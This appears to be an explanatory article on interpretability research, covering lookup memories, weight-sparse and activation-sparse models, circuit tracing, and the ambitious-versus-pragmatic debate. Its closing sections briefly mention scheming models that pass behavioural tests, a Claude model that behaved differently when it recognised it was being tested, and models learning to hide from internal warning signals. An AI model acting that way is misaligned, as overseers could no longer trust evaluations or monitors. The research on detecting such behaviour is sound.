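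The network that writes the lookups and uses the results is still a standard dense model. With the database switched off, it completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. Some of these completions are probably guesses based on the wording, but Zhao and colleagues say that some factual knowledge remains in the weights. Deleting a database entry therefore doesn't guarantee that it removes the fact from the model.

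Triples also leave out a lot. When the researchers gave a conventional model whole Wikipedia passages instead, it completed 75.8% of the T-REx statements, compared with 58.7% for a database model of the same size. But it did worse on biographies, and irrelevant passages easily distracted small models.

### Knowledge that reasoning needs

Zhao and colleagues distinguish specific knowledge, such as Napoleon's date of birth, from common knowledge, such as the fact that he had a mother and was born somewhere. They leave common knowledge in the weights because it applies in many contexts. A model also needs it to write lookups, since a query for someone's birthplace depends on the common knowledge that people have one.

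A model that can retrieve a stored fact can't necessarily reason with it. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) gradually damaged the memory of a model that stores facts in small experts. Over a wide range of damage, the model could still recall single facts but no longer combine two of them to answer a question.

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) found a similar gap with a different kind of store, which adds a fact by shifting a model's activations. The right word became a likely output only in the last sixth of the network, and the models did not use the fact as a premise. When the same facts were in the prompt, the models answered 94% of yes-or-no questions about them correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A database that inserts text has an advantage because the fact enters at the first layer and every later layer can use it. However, Zhao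 and colleagues did not test multi-step reasoning, which they consider outside their method's current scope.

Some knowledge is harder to keep in a lookup memory because a model needs it without any obvious reason to look it up. To understand the sentence "He ducked under the doorway like Abraham Lincoln", a reader has to know that Lincoln was tall, but the sentence never mentions height. A database can supply his exact height, 193 centimetres, once the model queries it. But the model's weights must already associate Lincoln with being tall for it to identify height as the relevant fact.

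## Readable architectures compared with dense models explained afterwards

A lookup memory can store much of a network's factual knowledge, but the network's computations remain unreadable. Researchers can either train a more readable network or extract readable parts from the dense one. Training a readable network helps with advanced models only if readable designs can be scaled up, or if small ones show something about large models.

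### How large each design has become

| Design | Large example | Built mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU, in which neurons compete | 64 layers, about 50 billion parameters | Readability |
| TopK gate on layer outputs | 24 layers, 2,048 channels | Readability |
| Sparse weights | 14.8 million nonzero weights | Readability |
| Memory layers | 64 million entries, 128 billion parameters | Efficiency |
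| Mixture of experts | 671 billion parameters, 37 billion used per token | Efficiency |

The mixture of experts in the last row is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. In the company's own tests, it performed about as well as the best closed models of the time. This shows that a network can reach advanced performance while leaving about 94% of its weights idle on each token. However, developers adopted expert sparsity to save computation, and its success is little evidence of readability, since the neurons inside an expert can still respond to several features.

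Of the designs meant to be readable, SoLU went furthest in size, although most neurons in its largest model remained hard to interpret.

Guide Labs designed its 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B (2026) to be interpretable. A developer can show without outside help that training works at this size, but outside researchers would have to test whether the model's explanations match its computation, using ablation on text that the company did not choose.

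Other designs change the network's basic operations. Barez and colleagues describe one that replaces each MLP with a sparse mixture of linear transformations, so that a unit can stand for an operation such as "add 3". Another, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, puts an adjustable curve on every connection instead of a single weight. Researchers can sometimes turn the curves into formulas, but nobody has convincingly shown that these networks work at the scale of large language models.

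### Why scattered zeros are slow

Gao and colleagues say that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as equally capable dense models, both to train and to run. This is because graphics processors can't easily skip zeros, even when 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero and need no multiplying.

An Nvidia H100's Tensor Cores multiply whole blocks of numbers, at about 989 trillion operations per second. Its other arithmetic units, mainly the general-purpose CUDA cores, can handle numbers one at a time but perform only about 60 trillion operations per second.

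Tensor Cores are fast because their work is regular. The chip copies a contiguous block of a matrix into a small, fast memory and uses each number several times before it fetches the next block. A block can have 128 × 256 = 32,768 entries. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, a block that size contains about 33 of them. The chance that it is empty is less than 1 in 100 trillion, so skipping empty blocks saves nothing.

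The alternative is to send only the nonzero weights to the CUDA cores. These are about 16 times slower, so even if collecting scattered weights took no time, this method could beat dense multiplication only when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it was faster below 1%. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the ideal speedup over dense multiplication would be about 60-fold, but the 1% threshold suggests that the real speedup would be closer to tenfold.

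Nvidia's chips also support a compromise in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Tensor Cores can then run up to twice as fast, though Gao and colleagues got a smaller speedup. Even a matrix that is 99.9% zeros gets at most a twofold speedup, because the pattern can't take advantage of the additional zeros.

Different chips would not remove the whole penalty. To avoid moving zeros, the hardware has to fetch each weight separately and send it to the right arithmetic unit. The wiring for this takes up chip space that a dense design can use for more arithmetic units. Gao and colleagues conclude that models with scattered zeros can never match dense ones in operations per chip.

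That limit applies to speed per operation, so a sparse model could still compete if it needed few enough operations. On an H100, even without any overhead, it would have to match a dense model's capability with about a sixteenth as many nonzero weights. Some saving is conceivable because the positions of the weights carry information, but nobody has shown one that large.

### What better engineering could save

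Training also requires extra computation, which better methods might reduce. Each training step performs three large multiplications for each weight matrix. One computes the layer's output, one passes the error back to the layer's input, and one computes how to change the weights. The first two use the sparse matrix, so hardware could in principle skip the zeros. The third multiplies two dense matrices, and its full result is needed because any weight that is now zero might become nonzero in the next update. Even if the first two took no time, training would still take about a third as long as before.

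Gao and colleagues suggest estimating which zeros are likely to change, or checking the zeros only occasionally. AdamW adds to the problem because it keeps running averages for every weight, including the zeros. Discarding most of these averages made training worse. The gradual move from dense to sparse also uses a lot of compute, as do the many neurons that die along the way.

They believe these problems are solvable, but left most of them alone because faster code would have made it harder to try new ideas quickly. They think they are unlikely to be able to make their models much larger without addressing these problems.

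A rough calculation shows how much compute their long-term goal, a readable model at the level of GPT-3, would take. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. With the same penalty of 100 to 1,000 times, a weight-sparse equivalent would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶, or between nine days and three months on a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed. That is possible, but it is a great deal of compute for a model with the abilities of 2020. The calculation assumes that a penalty estimated on tiny models would stay the same and, more doubtfully, that the larger model would still be readable.

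Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone will train frontier models, the most capable of their time, in this way. Combining sparse weights with experts might reduce the computation required. The router would leave most of the network idle, and each expert would have few connections to explain.

### Sparse activations suit the hardware better

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, made activations sparse instead of weights. Their MLPs use a gated design that is common in recent models:

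gate = ReLU(W_g h)

output = W_d (gate × W_u h)

Here the multiplication sign means entry-by-entry multiplication. A neuron whose gate is zero contributes nothing, so the chip can skip that neuron's row of W_u and column of W_d. The chip can fetch each such row or column in one piece, whereas the nonzero weights in a weight-sparse model are scattered.

Cetin and colleagues made over 99% of activations zero by adding a small penalty on their size, and they describe the effect on performance as negligible. At that level of sparsity, an MLP with 10,000 neurons has fewer than 100 active on an average token.

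Even so, models with billions of parameters ran only up to 20.5% faster and trained only up to 21.9% faster. The chip must still compute the whole gate to find out which neurons are active, a step that also limits TopK layers. If everything after the gate took no time, an MLP would run in a third of its usual time. The whole model would then run about twice as fast, since MLPs account for over 80% of the operations in larger models. The actual gain is much smaller because the chip also has to keep track of which neurons are active.

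Cetin and colleagues reduced this overhead by changing how the chip records the active neurons. Older formats list all of a token's active neurons together, which takes a separate pass over the results. In the new format, the chip writes a short list for each block of neurons as soon as the Tensor Cores finish that block. During training, a few tokens activate far more neurons than average, so the program stores those tokens in the ordinary dense form.

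The study was designed to reduce computation, so it doesn't establish that the active neurons are easier to understand. But it weakens the objection that sparse activity must make a model slower. The remaining drawback for a readable model is the extra width needed to give more features their own neurons.

### Replacing parts of a dense model with readable features

A dense model that already exists needs no new pretraining, so the work is in extracting its structure. SAEs extract features from the model's activations, but this is only the first step towards a circuit. Gao and colleagues point to circuits built from SAE features that needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour.

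Anthropic's circuit tracing produces simpler diagrams by using cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers. One feature can therefore replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's production models, which are far more capable than any weight-sparse model.

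For one prompt, the method draws a graph of active features and the influence of each on the others. In the form that Barez and colleagues give, the influence of a source feature on a target feature is

influence = z Σ_ℓ r · J_ℓ w_ℓ

where z is the source feature's activation, w_ℓ is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and r is the target feature's read vector. J_ℓ describes how the attention heads and the residual stream carry a change from layer ℓ to the target. If the source has an activation of 2 and the sum is 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the target.

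The method keeps the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt. On the string-closing task, the graph could show that information about the quote type moved from the opening quotation mark to the end of the string, but not how the head found the opening mark, which it did using the query and key in the weight-sparse circuit. Later work has made some progress on attention, but Gao and colleagues say that its explanations usually remain complicated because the computation is spread across several heads.

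The graph also leaves out whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. It describes a single prompt, so a new prompt needs a new graph. The connections between features that hold for all prompts are too noisy to use directly. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, whatever method researchers use to find it.

Draye and colleagues (2026), whose work Barez and colleagues describe, combine the two approaches. They fine-tune an existing model until each attention head attends to only a few tokens, and its performance stays close to the original model's. Transcoder graphs of the fine-tuned model involve fewer components.

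### Splitting the weights themselves

The parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues splits a network's weights into parts that each read one direction and write another. A second trained network predicts which parts matter on a given input. The parts add up to the original weights, so the description doesn't depend on an approximate copy of the activations. It still doesn't explain what each direction means or why the second network selects the parts it does.

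Yan and colleagues tried to get sparse connections as well. Their method, sparse weight decomposition, replaces a dense matrix W with the product of two sparse ones, A and B. It minimises the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of inputs h, while limiting the total number of nonzero entries in A and B. (Here h is a row of numbers, so the matrices stand on its right.) Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit. The column determines what the unit reads and the row determines where it writes.

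A program fits the two matrices by adjusting A while holding B fixed, then B while holding A fixed, and repeating. This doesn't require gradient descent through the whole model. When Yan and colleagues replaced a single matrix, their method needed less than 1% as much data as transcoders and parameter decomposition to reproduce the model's predictions equally well. The resulting circuits also had fewer connections. This held for GPT-2 and for one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B.

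Two control methods each split the GPT-2 matrix exactly into two dense matrices. The circuits from those versions needed more connections, so the advantage comes from the zeros and not just from splitting the matrix.

They then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. Small errors accumulated across layers, and the loss was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero values reduced it to 3.44. A model trained with sparse weights from the start, with about the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. That model was trained on 2.9 billion tokens, while the decomposition used 21 million. The second figure excludes the original dense model's training, which is reasonable when that model already exists.

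However, this is a weak comparison with the readable models of Gao and colleagues. About a third of the weights in each model were nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also switched off activation sparsity in the model they trained.

The new units have many more connections than neurons in OpenAI's sparse models, which have a few dozen. The researchers inspected a version of GPT-2 with 9,208 units across 12 MLP output matrices, or about 767 per matrix. If the two sparse matrices together keep half as many entries as the original, a unit has on average about 1,500 of 3,840 possible connections. A circuit can therefore have fewer connections than a transcoder's and still be hard for a person to follow.

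The decomposition also depends on the sample of inputs used to fit it. Yan and colleagues also fitted A and B to the weights alone. With strong sparsity, this version was closer to the original weights than the one fitted with inputs, but worse at reproducing the model's predictions. A decomposition fitted to ordinary text may therefore be accurate on that text but wrong about rare inputs.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a matrix has many such decompositions and that theirs may depend on the sample, the starting point and the number of zeros. They checked the meaning of only six units, which is a very small sample. Four seemed to concern numbers or quantities, which fits the task of comparing numbers.

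### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

Gao and colleagues propose using a weight-sparse model as a readable substitute for a particular dense one. They train the sparse model alongside the dense model and connect the two with *bridges*, which translate between their activations before every attention layer and every MLP. An encoder f converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder g converts them back.

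Matching the final predictions would not be enough, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. The training loss therefore includes three extra terms besides the usual prediction error. The first makes the translations accurate:

Σᵢ NMSE(fᵢ(hᵢ_dense), hᵢ_sparse) + NMSE(gᵢ(hᵢ_sparse), hᵢ_dense)

NMSE is the squared error divided by a measure of the activations' normal size, and i runs over the layers. The other two terms test whether the translated activations are usable:

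Σᵢ KL(y, sparse layers from i onwards, starting from fᵢ(hᵢ_dense))

Σᵢ KL(y, dense layers from i onwards, starting from gᵢ(hᵢ_sparse))

Here y is the dense model's prediction, and KL measures how much another prediction differs from it. In the second term, the dense model runs the first part of the computation and the sparse model runs the rest. In the third, the order is reversed. If the sparse model organised its computation very differently from the dense model, these hybrids would predict badly.

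A four-layer model has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to choose a dense or sparse version of each. The two KL terms cover only the hybrids that switch once between dense and sparse. Training on every combination would be a stronger requirement, but it would take much more compute.

The researchers tested bridges on a four-layer dense model with two tasks. In the first, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quote to its value for a single quotation mark, then used the bridge to translate this change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark.

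The second task is to predict how a line of Python ends based on its first word, with a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. One channel in the sparse model has strongly negative values on lines that begin with words such as `if` or `while`. The researchers gave the dense model a `return True` line and moved the channel towards its `while True` value. This made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the first task.

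Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The results are good evidence that the bridges line up some features in the two models, but weaker evidence that the models use the same circuit. A decoder trained to predict dense activations would learn which direction in the dense model corresponds to the type of quote. Steering along that direction could work even if the two models computed the type of quote differently.

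A simpler method might work as well. A researcher could run the dense model on a single-quoted and a double-quoted prompt, then steer it with the difference in activations. Barez and colleagues report that when labelled examples are available, methods that use them often steer models better than SAEs do. Bridges would be more useful if they revealed a mechanism that this comparison misses.

Bridges also require the extra compute that sparse training takes. To limit this, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on text related to one important behaviour, such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests. Such a model would explain much less of the dense model, and it might miss deception that differed from the training examples.

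### Whether to aim for complete understanding

These technical choices reflect a dispute about how much researchers should try to understand. Leo Gao, the lead author of the weight-sparse work, defends the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, partly because researchers often can't tell from behaviour alone which explanation is right. An honest model and a scheming one could give the same answers in every test. He compares behavioural testing to adding print statements to a faulty program, which yields a few clues at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger.

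His other reason is that future systems may differ greatly from current ones. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

Gao also argues that progress is measurable. Researchers can write an explanation of a feature, use it to predict the feature's activations, and run the model on those predictions. If the explanation is complete, performance should not fall. He says existing techniques score zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised, so there is plenty of room for improvement. As evidence of progress, he cites a 2022 circuit explanation that involved over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and omitted the MLPs. His team explains behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect because his team built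 new models instead of explaining an existing one.

A commenter on Gao's post objected that nobody could hold all the detail of a capable model in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't solve this, because being certain of an answer requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Weaker, approximate arguments have practical problems, because other components sometimes compensate when researchers remove one, and some attention heads work against the right answer. The commenter thought a goal modest enough to be achievable would no longer differ much from the pragmatic approach, but supported most of the same research.

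Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind takes that approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team moved away from complete reverse engineering. The team now picks problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measures progress on smaller tasks that stand in for them. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or steering its activations, and developing new methods only when those fail.

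Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how Anthropic researchers studied whether a Claude Sonnet model behaved differently when it recognised that it was being tested. Simple steering was more effective than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of interpretability probably dead.

The Claude example supports the pragmatic approach for a problem researchers had already identified, but it is less relevant to Gao's worry about problems nobody knows to look for. Another commenter on his post added that optimising a model against any internal warning signal rewards hiding what the signal detects. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade, but the commenter thought reaching it might take ten years and a great deal of help from AI, so part of the disagreement is about how much time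 is left.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject the ambitious goal more firmly. They argue that years of effort have failed to give insight into how AI behaves, and that the field rests on a flawed assumption. As Yan and colleagues summarise the concern, the mechanisms of a large nonlinear model may have no compact description that people could understand. Gao and colleagues accept that this concern could prove correct for complex tasks. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, starting from behaviour and broad patterns in a model's representations.

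The doubt is partly right for factual knowledge, because a large collection of unrelated facts has no short description. Such a collection can still be easy to use, as a phone book is. The doubt is more serious for abilities such as planning, where an explanation may have to cover thousands of interacting parts at once. The circuits for quotation marks and brackets are too simple to be evidence either way.

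### Small readable models as specimens

Gao wants to study weight-sparse models as biologists study fruit flies, so his plan can work even if these models don't reach the frontier. He proposes building a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, next. He expects it to teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Gao and colleagues hope to continue up to GPT-3 and to find recurring patterns in the circuits that they could then look for in frontier models.

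He acknowledges that even the current models are far from this. Randomly chosen neurons and connections are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

The plan depends on large dense models using the same patterns as sparse ones. The most encouraging evidence comes from the bracket task, where dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. But those models were small too, and Sheng and Fu found low overlap between sparse and dense circuits, which is some reason for caution.

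A pragmatic researcher could accept small readable models only if they help with a problem in a model people use. A good test would be to find a mechanism in a small readable model and use it to predict an unknown failure in a much larger dense one. If simpler methods found the same failure first, the readable model would have added little.

A small weight-sparse model trained on facts about a few thousand invented people might show how a model gets from a name to a stored fact, which Google DeepMind's team could not fully explain in a dense model. Researchers could then look for the same procedure in a larger model, but they would still need another method to find out which facts the larger model had stored.
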